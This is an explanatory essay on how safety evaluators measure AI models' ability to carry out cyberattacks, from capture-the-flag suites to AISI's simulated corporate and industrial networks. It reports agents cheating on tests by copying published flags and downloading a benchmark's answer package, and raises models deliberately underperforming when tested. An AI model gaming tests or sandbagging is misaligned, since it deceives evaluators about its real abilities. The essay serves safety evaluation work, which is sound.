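# Can safety evaluations keep pace with AI systems that carry out complete cyberattacks?

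## What these tests are for and what a complete attack involves

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The evaluators give the model a target, usually one they have built themselves, and a goal, such as finding a hidden file. They also give it the software it needs to act, and they record how far it gets. The tests are meant to show developers and governments what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state, preferably before either has access to it. Other tests are needed to find out whether a model would attack anybody without instructions and whether its public version would refuse to help.

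The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It later added capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are self-contained security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text, and then cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks two years earlier, and that a model had now completed an attack on its simulated corporate network from start to finish for the first time. On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range in every run they completed.

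### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Booz Allen's consultancy report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also lists seven but divides them differently, with separate stages for stealing credentials and for moving between machines. The order of the stages matters more than their labels, and five plain stages are enough to describe an intrusion.

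Marlow & Finch, a fictional furniture maker, keeps its unreleased designs on one computer in the design office, and an attacker wants to copy them. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning who works there and which of the company's systems can be reached from outside. The attacker then gains initial access by taking over a sales assistant's account. That account gives access to little besides the showroom diary, so the attacker has to gain privileges, meaning the rights of someone with more access, such as the IT manager. With those rights, the attacker moves between machines, from the sales laptop to the shared file server and on towards the design office. Finally, the attacker achieves the objective by copying the designs. A different attacker might lock the files and demand a ransom.

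Many tests skip the first stage of an attack, which is getting into the network. AISI described its early 2026 ranges as attack chains that begin at initial network access, which at Marlow & Finch would mean starting with the sales laptop already under the attacker's control. When evaluators say a model completed an attack on such a range, they mean it completed every step from that point on.

One reason to test the whole chain is to find out whether AI makes the hardest stages of an attack easier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that every kind of attack has bottlenecks, stages that take so much time or skill that they have kept most attackers out. A model does the most damage where it reduces the time or skill a bottleneck requires. After studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to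 use AI in cyberattacks, they concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting software flaws and had neglected reconnaissance, hiding from defenders and keeping access once gained. A model could therefore score high on one kind of puzzle without making the bottlenecks in a real attack any easier to get through.

### Why the chain is harder than its links

Suppose the attacker at Marlow & Finch finds a password in an old document, but it does not work on the design computer. The password may be out of date, or it may belong to another machine that the attacker saw three hours earlier and has forgotten. To get further, the attacker must be able to change plans, remember earlier findings, and notice and back out of mistakes, little of which is needed to solve a short puzzle.

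A rough calculation shows how much recovering from mistakes matters. AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If an attacker had a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish about 19% of the time. With one retry at each failed step, it would finish about 92% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and some errors cannot be undone, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests how a modest gain in correcting mistakes could let a model that seldom finishes an attack finish most of the time.

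Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has a private set of attack scenarios called *CyScenarioBench*. The company reported that models commonly did well on individual tasks but then failed to put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors, though its article gives no figures for how often. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular described a scheme for rating the difficulty of scenarios and estimated that a full operation takes an expert weeks or months. Irregular tried the scheme on a published ten-step reconstruction of a Russian espionage group's methods. The hardest step scored 3.4 on a scale that normally ends at 10, and the whole scenario scored 5.4, partly because the formula adds points for planning. These scores reflect Irregular's judgement of what people find hard, so they aren't independent evidence about models.

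In measurements from *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, AI systems exploited real web vulnerabilities and made progress inside company-like networks. However, they struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in, and their results varied widely from run to run. These findings date from June 2026, and by December they no longer fairly described the strongest models on AISI's ranges.

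### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or connect to a network. Evaluators turn it into an agent, a system that acts over many steps, by adding a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer inside the test and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next command. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the parts of a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. Scaffolds for long tasks often keep notes as well, because an attack can produce more text than a model can take in at once.

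Each turn uses tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt, much like the time limit in an exam. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when testing single skills and up to 100 million on its ranges. A model may still be making progress when its budget runs out, and a larger budget generally brings a higher score.

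Released models also carry safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, that limit the help they give with hacking. If a model refuses a task, evaluators learn nothing about its skill, and a determined attacker may find a way past the refusal or steal a copy of the model and retrain it. Evaluators therefore often test a version with its safeguards turned off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes the institute's approach as testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. As AISI warned when it published its December figures, results from such tests do not show what an ordinary customer would get.

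### Who runs the tests and who uses them

Developers test their own models first and have the fullest access to them. AISI tests models from many developers, before and after release. By its own count, it tested more than 30 systems in roughly its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examined a Chinese model and included a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Contractors such as Irregular sell testing to developers. Academic groups and independent laboratories publish benchmarks that outsiders can inspect and rerun, but they usually lack the early access that governments and contractors get.

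Independent testing is useful in part because developers have a stake in the results. But AISI warned in its early guidance that the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. They often compare them with a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance that triggers stronger safeguards. Governments use them to prepare. AISI tracks the rate of progress for this purpose and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security. On the day AISI published its December result, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking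 abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Each of these decisions depends on inferring a model's ability from its test results, and that inference is much safer when the model succeeds than when it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a task is able to do it, so a success sets a lower bound on the model's ability. A failure sets no upper bound, because the cause may lie in the model, or in the scaffold, the instructions or the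 budget, and evaluators have no principled method for telling whether a better combination would have worked.

Their main example comes from an earlier generation of models. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common class of memory flaws. A project named Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Taking the 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of fourteen.

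The lower bound also needs care. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real targets do not come from a standard set. AISI therefore kept its April finding close to what it had tested, saying that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside the network. The words "at least" allow for the model being capable of more.

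Evaluators can still learn something from a model's failure. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the danger of misuse, provided they are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, though they judged that evaluations at the time fell well short of this. Evaluators do have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to train a model further on the dangerous task. If they try hard with those advantages and fail, an amateur will probably fail as well. This reasoning is much weaker for a state with large resources, and it no longer holds once the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, in which case even a thorough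 effort could mislead.

The asymmetry shows up in how developers word their findings. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of Astra, then unreleased, that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the top threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI no longer had grounds to assume that Astra fell below that threshold, though it had not demonstrated that Astra reached it.

### What keeping pace would mean

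An evaluation keeps pace with the models if it still separates them, still shows their limits, and still reports in time to matter.

A test separates models if a more capable one scores visibly higher than a less capable one. It shows a model's limits if the model fails some part of it under conditions the evaluators have stated. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. A test is usually called saturated when scores are so high that it no longer does one or the other, and it can do one without the other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting software flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%, which separates them but shows no limit for Astra. On evasion, the skill of staying hidden from security tools, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These scores show limits for both models, at least in Irregular's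 set-up, but barely separate them. The two may be equally good at evasion.

How soon test results are needed depends on the decision. Developers deciding whether to release a model need them before the release. In its early guidance, AISI estimated that a light automated check and its report would take one to two weeks, and a deep investigation by experts several weeks. Companies that need to repair their defences need results before attackers get hold of models of similar ability. It is harder to meet developers' hope that tests will detect milder warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the ability may follow the warning signs before the next round of testing, or appear at the same time. If the worry is that the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, even a test at the end of training may be too late, because the developer could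 already be using the model internally.

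## Tests of single hacking skills and how models reached their ceiling

Capture-the-flag challenges come from contests in which teams of people earn points for each hidden string, or flag, they find. A challenge might involve breaking a badly designed cipher or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Evaluators gather dozens of these challenges into a suite and give them to an AI model one at a time, so each tests a single skill or a few related ones.

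### How a suite works

Evaluators could base a challenge on Marlow & Finch, the fictional furniture maker. They would copy just its file server, leave a flaw in the copy, and put a flag in a folder that only the IT manager should be able to open. They would run the copy in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. The agent would receive a short description, some tools and the server's address, and work until it submitted the correct flag or ran out of tokens. The evaluators would then delete the container and start the next attempt with a fresh one.

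A program can score each attempt automatically by comparing the submitted string with the correct flag. Flags are also hard to guess. In December 2025 CAISI published a review of its logs from Cybench, a public suite of 40 challenges from past contests. Every model had tried to guess the flag on at least one challenge, and no guess was correct.

Evaluators usually grade challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI uses four levels. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the make-up of a 70-task subset of its 96-task suite:

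| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

These labels are approximate. Seven months earlier, AISI had described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience.

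### From beginner tasks to expert tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the best models succeeded on less than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. AISI generally averaged ten attempts at each task per model. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) also reported that by August 2025 Anthropic's Claude had competed in student hacking competitions for a year and beaten nearly all the human entrants with very little help.

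Models took longer to succeed at expert tasks. AISI wrote in April 2026 that no model had completed any of them before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them.

The 73% is an average over five runs per task, each with up to 50 million tokens. AISI capped runs on the two easier levels at 2.5 million tokens, so a model's scores on easy and hard tasks in the April results are not directly comparable. The number of expert tasks is also small. If the April figure came from about eight tasks, as in the July subset, then a model that went from always failing one task to always solving it would raise its average by more than twelve percentage points. One task cannot explain the jump from zero to 73%, but it could easily explain a gap of five or ten points between two strong models.

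By May the suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Under the same cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

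A model solved all the longest tasks a month after failing more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. Part of the explanation may be that AISI was testing a newer version of the model by then. But a task's length also differs from its difficulty, because a day-long task can be routine work and even a short task can require an idea that only a specialist would have.

AISI uses the suite to estimate time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimate requires models to fail sometimes, and with no cap on tokens they failed too rarely for AISI to calculate one. AISI therefore keeps the low token cap and a simple scaffold, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do. This is a reasonable way to continue the trend line, but the suite now shows the limits of the strongest models mainly when AISI restricts them.

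### Public benchmarks

The same thing has happened to AI benchmarks more generally. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of its annual AI Index, warns that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Its main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, on which leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year.

In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) applied the warning to hacking. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". He said Armadin's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells continuous testing by AI attackers, so Slater has a commercial reason to dismiss free benchmarks and praise his own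 agents. Those agents had also benefited from additional training and human expertise, which most published scores do not include.

Results published in the same quarter suggest that he was right about his own system but premature about others. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined several existing tests into one and ran a range of models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on ordinary puzzles, solving 75% of a basic set of 23 challenges and 46% of the Cybench challenges they used. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose own security model, alias1, was in the comparison. This conflict of interest is less worrying because alias1 scored lower, at 67% and 31%.

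They described the basic set as saturated at 75%, which uses the word loosely. If the best model still fails a quarter of the challenges, the test can show a lot about that model's limits, unless the remaining challenges are faulty.

Models sometimes fail a challenge because the challenge itself is broken. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found faults in 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, an older public suite, while preparing it for their experiments in *CTFusion*. The faults included missing files and incomplete materials. Failing a broken challenge doesn't measure the model's skill, and if a suite has enough of them, the highest possible score is well below 100%. When a model's score stalls at 90%, evaluators have to read through the failures to tell whether the limit comes from the model or the suite.

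CAIBench also shows why evaluators moved from quizzes to puzzles. On a long multiple-choice test of security knowledge, the small open model Qwen3-32B scored 88% and GPT-5 scored 87%, so the two would have seemed equally dangerous. But GPT-5 solved 28% of the puzzles in Cybench, while Qwen3-32B solved 10%.

The lowest puzzle score in CAIBench was on robots. An agent using alias1, a model from 2025, solved 6 of 27 challenges (22%) involving industrial arms, mobile robots and similar machines. The researchers called robotics security a blind spot for AI, but they ran only alias1, their own model, on these challenges, so the result is weak evidence about AI in general.

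Replacing benchmarks that have become too easy for models is getting more expensive. Later in July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that accurate security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive to build because larger tests use more and more computing power.

### When the answers are already public

A model may also score well on a public suite by using answers that other people worked out. After a contest, players and organisers often publish write-ups of the solutions. If these end up in a model's training data, which researchers call data contamination, the model may remember the solution or even the flag itself. A model with internet access can also look the answer up during the test. Blocking the internet prevents this, but the model can still recall solutions it learned in training. Writing new challenges deals with both problems until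 someone publishes the solutions.

Lee and his co-authors tried to measure the combined effect. They ran agents built on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. They then entered the agents in five live contests in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Leaked answers probably explain some of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

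In another experiment, the same researchers kept the challenges unchanged but told an agent to rely on its own reasoning and not use any knowledge of the specific challenge from its training. Across two models, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The drop also suggests that some successes depended on memory of the challenges, but models cannot reliably ignore what they remember, and the instruction may have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge too.

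The evidence that agents look answers up is much clearer, because it is recorded in their logs. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old suite rose from about 13% to 24%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, mostly by copying the flag directly. In one case the agent downloaded the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

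CAISI found far less of this. In a summary of its review, it reported that successful cheating of this kind accounted for at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The four cases it confirmed all involved OpenAI models, three with GPT-5 and one with o3. The two findings are compatible because the risk depends heavily on how evaluators configure the test. Lee and his co-authors had set up their agent to begin every challenge with a web search, as human players do, while CAISI was reviewing ordinary test runs.

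AISI is better protected because it does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, but a model can still find an unintended shortcut inside the test. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. A submitted flag proves that the agent obtained the string, but evaluators still have to check how the agent obtained it.

### What a puzzle leaves out

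Even an accurate score on new challenges measures only part of what an attacker has to do. In the file-server challenge at Marlow & Finch, the agent knows which machine to attack and knows that somebody has put a flaw in it. A real attacker has to choose among laptops, printers and servers, many of which offer no way in, and decide when to give up on one and try another.

The agent in the challenge also needs nothing from any other machine, so it never has to carry a password from one machine to another. If it crashes the file server, the evaluators can start again with a fresh copy, whereas at the company the server would stay down and the IT manager would probably investigate.

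AISI's results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that these differences matter. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the single-skill tasks, but got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated corporate network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the network. Both models compared less well with Claude models on the network than on the single-skill tasks, although AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

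### Why 95% and 99% are so different

Simple arithmetic explains some of this gap, because every step of an attack has to succeed. The earlier estimate of a 19% chance of finishing AISI's 32-step corporate range assumed a 95% success rate per step, with independent steps and no retries (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 99% success rate per step, the chance is about 72%. A gain of four percentage points on each step therefore makes the whole attack almost four times as likely to succeed.

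A puzzle suite is bad at detecting gains of this size. Over 40 attempts, a model with a 95% success rate would fail about twice, and a model with a 99% rate would usually not fail at all. Luck could easily produce that difference. So a suite stops being able to tell models apart at about the point where small differences between them start to matter most for long attacks.

Even without retries, real attacks would differ from this calculation because some steps are much harder than others. An agent that always succeeded on 31 of the steps and had a 19% chance on the remaining one would finish as often as an agent with a 95% chance on every step, but practice on the 31 steps would not help it. AISI's results look more like this than like failures spread evenly across the steps. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether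 models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long task.

The steps also aren't independent. An agent that understands the network early will probably do better at every later step, while one that misreads it will keep making related mistakes. If an agent succeeds on 99% of steps in half its runs and 91% in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it would finish the attack about 39% of the time instead of 19%. Evaluators therefore can't reliably use a model's average score on separate puzzles to calculate how often it will complete an attack, and have to run the whole attack to find out.

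### What the suites are still good for

CTF suites still separate weaker models, so Slater's "useless" is too strong. Some of these weaker models are open-weight, which means that developers cannot monitor or withdraw them after release and users can remove their safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. The single-skill tasks helped AISI estimate this gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, gave AISI far more data for this comparison than its few simulated networks could.

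The suites can also show what a given level of skill costs. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so their scores were the same. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make more than forty attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

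## Simulated networks with a built-in route: how they are made and scored

To test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, evaluators put it in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. In most ranges used so far, the designers planted a route, a series of weaknesses leading from the agent's starting point to its goal. Evaluators therefore know the attack is possible and can measure how far along the route each agent gets.

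AISI began building ranges because CTF challenges were too unlike the attacks it was worried about. Ghanem (2025) gave the institute's reasons in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Most CTF challenges run only on Linux servers, whereas company networks also contain Windows machines. If a challenge has several machines, each can usually reach all the others, so an agent can map them with one quick scan. Challenges also contain few false leads and rarely any security monitoring.

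Contest organisers leave these things out partly because they would bore the players. Much of an intrusion is tedious work, such as searching machines that turn out to hold nothing useful. Ghanem thought evaluators should test it anyway, because it is probably one of the bottlenecks where the difference between people and models matters most. AISI decided to build complete networks from scratch rather than add decoys and Windows machines to its existing puzzles one at a time.

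### The parts of a range

Suppose evaluators wanted to turn all of Marlow & Finch into a range. They would start with the sales laptops, the file server, the IT manager's computer and the design office's computer, each with the operating system that a company like this would use. They would also add decoys, which would be printers and other machines with no weakness useful to an attacker.

Next they would lay out the network, with firewalls that let the sales laptops reach the file server but not the design office, so the agent would have to find a machine that could reach both. This layout also makes the agent revisit its earlier work, since something it learned in the sales department may become useful only in another part of the company.

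The planted route runs through this layout. For example, an old document on the file server might help the agent get into the IT manager's account, which might have access to the design office. Each weakness has to lead to the next, and the designers have to check that the route works from end to end.

AISI starts the agent inside the network. Ghanem said this was because attackers have many ways to get in and the institute was more interested in what a model could do afterwards.

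The route ends at the objective. Evaluators can check whether the agent has had a real effect, such as getting the furniture designs out of the network, instead of looking for a flag. In an industrial range, they can simulate one of the small computers that control machinery and see whether the agent can change what that computer does.

Evaluators also set milestones along the route, such as taking control of the file server. Without them, a model that found nothing would get the same score as one that came within a step of the designs. Ghanem said evaluators can measure partial progress by fixing the milestones in advance or by having another AI system read the logs and summarise where the agent got stuck.

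After every attempt, the evaluators have to reset the range. The agent may have changed passwords, crashed the file server or left itself a way back in. If any of these changes remained, the next attempt would be easier or harder, and the scores would not be comparable.

### Why ranges take so long to build

AISI looked at existing ranges before building its own, but none quite met its needs. Most ranges on the market are for training people. They usually demonstrate one security weakness and restrict what trainees can do, so trainees seldom have to work out where to look. Other companies had built ranges for the AI systems of the early 2020s, which had very different strengths and weaknesses from language models.

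Generating ranges automatically would be quicker. A program can pick weaknesses from a list and join them into a route, but placing consistent clues across a network is much harder to automate. At Marlow & Finch, a delivery schedule on the file server might mention the computer that sends designs to the factory. That clue only helps if the computer exists, has the right name and sits in the right part of the network, so somebody has to plan the company as a whole.

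Simulated networks are also harder to host than puzzles. Most puzzles run in containers, which share the core of the host machine's operating system, so it is difficult to put Windows computers and Linux servers side by side. AISI instead divides powerful physical servers into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. This gives the institute close control over which machines can reach each other and lets it install outdated software fairly safely.

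Few people have the skills to build all this, and most of them are busy defending real networks. Companies rarely keep a good replica of their own systems, because their engineers would rather spend the time securing the real ones. In May 2026, fifteen months after Ghanem's talk, AISI still had only two ranges to report on.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with weak security. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that the agent has to follow to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

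The agent uses a simple scaffold and a standard collection of security tools. When the record of its work gets too long, the model summarises the earlier part and continues from the summary. The scaffold confirms when the agent has completed the whole task, but not when it has completed a step, because that would let the agent know it was still on the planted route, which no real attacker would know.

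Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Security specialists call these computers operational technology (OT) and office computers information technology (IT). The range also has IT sections, and an agent can get stuck there without showing what it could do to the industrial equipment.

In results AISI published in April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps and never finished.

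Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is higher than its typical result because it completed every step in three attempts. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, which leaves about 18 for each of the other seven. Its unfinished attempts therefore got only a step or two further, on average, than Opus 4.6 did, and most of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three complete attempts.

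Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections. AISI noted that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI initially reported that it had done so in 2 of 10 attempts and had not finished Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI gave the figure for The Last Ones as 3 of 10. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested earlier did less well, so a result from a range applies only to the version tested.

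The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the attack and could not recover from simple errors without human help. The report also noted that most evaluations tested isolated skills, so it had few results from complete attacks. Its conclusion fits the performance of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month and which completed half of The Last Ones on average. By May, however, a model was finishing that range in more than half of its attempts.

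Whether 6 out of 10 counts as reliable depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. If attempts were independent and failure had no consequences, an attacker with a 60% chance each time would succeed at least once in three attempts about 94% of the time. Failure has almost no consequences for the agent in AISI's two ranges, which have no active defenders, but at a real company it might alert the IT manager and ruin any further attempts. The February judgement no longer holds for small, undefended simulated networks, but AISI's results don't show whether it still holds for well-defended ones.

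The February report also reported no known real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish, but Irregular has since referred to a group of AI agents that kept up an intrusion for several days without human direction.

### Scenarios built as trees

AISI's two ranges cover only a few kinds of attack. Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers more and focuses more on the agent's choices. Irregular structures each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it as branches. Each point in the tree lists what the attacker must have before taking that step.

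At Marlow & Finch, one branch might go through the IT manager's computer and another through a designer who works from home. An agent without access to the designer's account cannot use the second branch yet. Evaluators can compare the agent's actions with the tree to tell whether it picked an available branch, went down a dead end or tried to use access it didn't have.

Irregular tests models at three levels: a single task, one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. The single-branch tests help explain failures in the full campaign. If an agent can complete a branch when tested on it alone but never gets through it during a campaign, the problem is probably its planning rather than its technique.

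To write a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident, identifies the decisions the attackers faced and builds a new network around those decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees, whose caution varies with their job, and recordings of simulated meetings that contain information the agent needs. The company says its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still crude. It keeps the scenarios private to avoid data contamination, so outsiders cannot check how realistic or difficult they are.

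Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives results for 11 long scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of them at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved, but it succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, the model succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at those seven.

The same model did far better on single tasks. It solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard tasks at least once and averaged 98% on those that simulated network attacks. This supports Irregular's claim that models often fail to combine the parts of an attack, although the model's weakness at evasion may explain some of the failures.

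Models have also improved less suddenly on the scenarios than on AISI's ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 solved more of them than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved one that GPT-5.5 had missed. Because the test has several scenarios of different kinds, a single improvement is less likely to take a model from failing the whole test to passing it.

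### An open set of ranges

Researchers at Fudan University let anyone download *AgentCyberRange* rather than keeping it secret. The first part tests attacks from outside, using 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, of which 18 were zero-days and 36 were added by the researchers. The second part tests attacks that continue inside a company, using eight networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of those machines are on an attack route and the rest are decoys, so the agent has to work out which machines matter, the kind of sorting that Ghanem found missing from puzzles.

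The researchers also built a shared pipeline, CAGE, to make results comparable. AI developers supply their own scaffolds, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and each scaffold expects instructions in a different form. CAGE translates a common set of instructions for each one, sets up the target, records what the agent does and cleans up afterwards. It also records why each run ended, so that evaluators don't mistake a lost connection for a lack of skill.

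CAGE verifies the agent's success itself instead of relying on the agent's account. In the company networks, it uses marker files to check which machines the agent has broken into and whether the agent has ordinary or full control of each. For web applications, it checks that an attack had its intended effect and that the agent used the flaw listed in the benchmark.

In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 with Codex did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks. Each network task is only part of one of the eight attacks, so 31.7% is not the share of attacks completed. The best agents took over almost everything in some networks but got no further than the entry point in others.

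The researchers then gave the agents hints. A map of the network helped several of them very little. When the researchers added details of the specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose to 46.3%. The model still failed more than half of the tasks, so finding the weaknesses was only part of its difficulty.

Judging by the logs, there were other causes too. Agents wasted a lot of effort on decoys and often failed to look for information that would help them later. In one network, agents took over the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords they needed next. None of the tested agents completed that route without hints, and an agent designed for security testing also failed.

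The scores also depend on the limits on each attempt. Agents had up to 500 actions and two hours for each company network. GLM-5.1 used 111 minutes on average, so the time limit probably cut off many of its attempts. AISI allows far longer attempts on The Last Ones, so GPT-5.5's results on the two tests are not comparable.

AgentCyberRange runs in containers, which makes it easy to share and reset. But it does not test attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers. A similar limitation led AISI to choose virtual machines. Publishing the whole benchmark lets other researchers check it but makes data contamination more likely.

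### What a step count hides

Step counts let evaluators compare models that never finish an attack, but they treat every step as equal. In Irregular's ten-step espionage example, the hardest step scored 3.4 for difficulty and another scored 0.8. A model that completes 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in The Last Ones may have done much less than 69% of the work if the hardest steps come late.

An average also doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. One model might stop at step 22 every time, while another finishes half its attempts and stops at step 12 in the rest. Both average 22 steps, but only the second ever steals the data. AISI's results show the same problem on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at around 22 steps, although AISI had reported two complete attacks for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview.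 Evaluators therefore need to report the number of completed attacks alongside the average, and preferably where each unfinished attempt stopped.

Scoring is also difficult when an agent leaves the planted route. The agent at Marlow & Finch might find a forgotten backup of the designs on the file server and copy them without touching the IT manager's computer. It would then achieve the objective while skipping half the steps. A scorer who counts only planned steps would rank it below an agent that followed the route but failed at the end.

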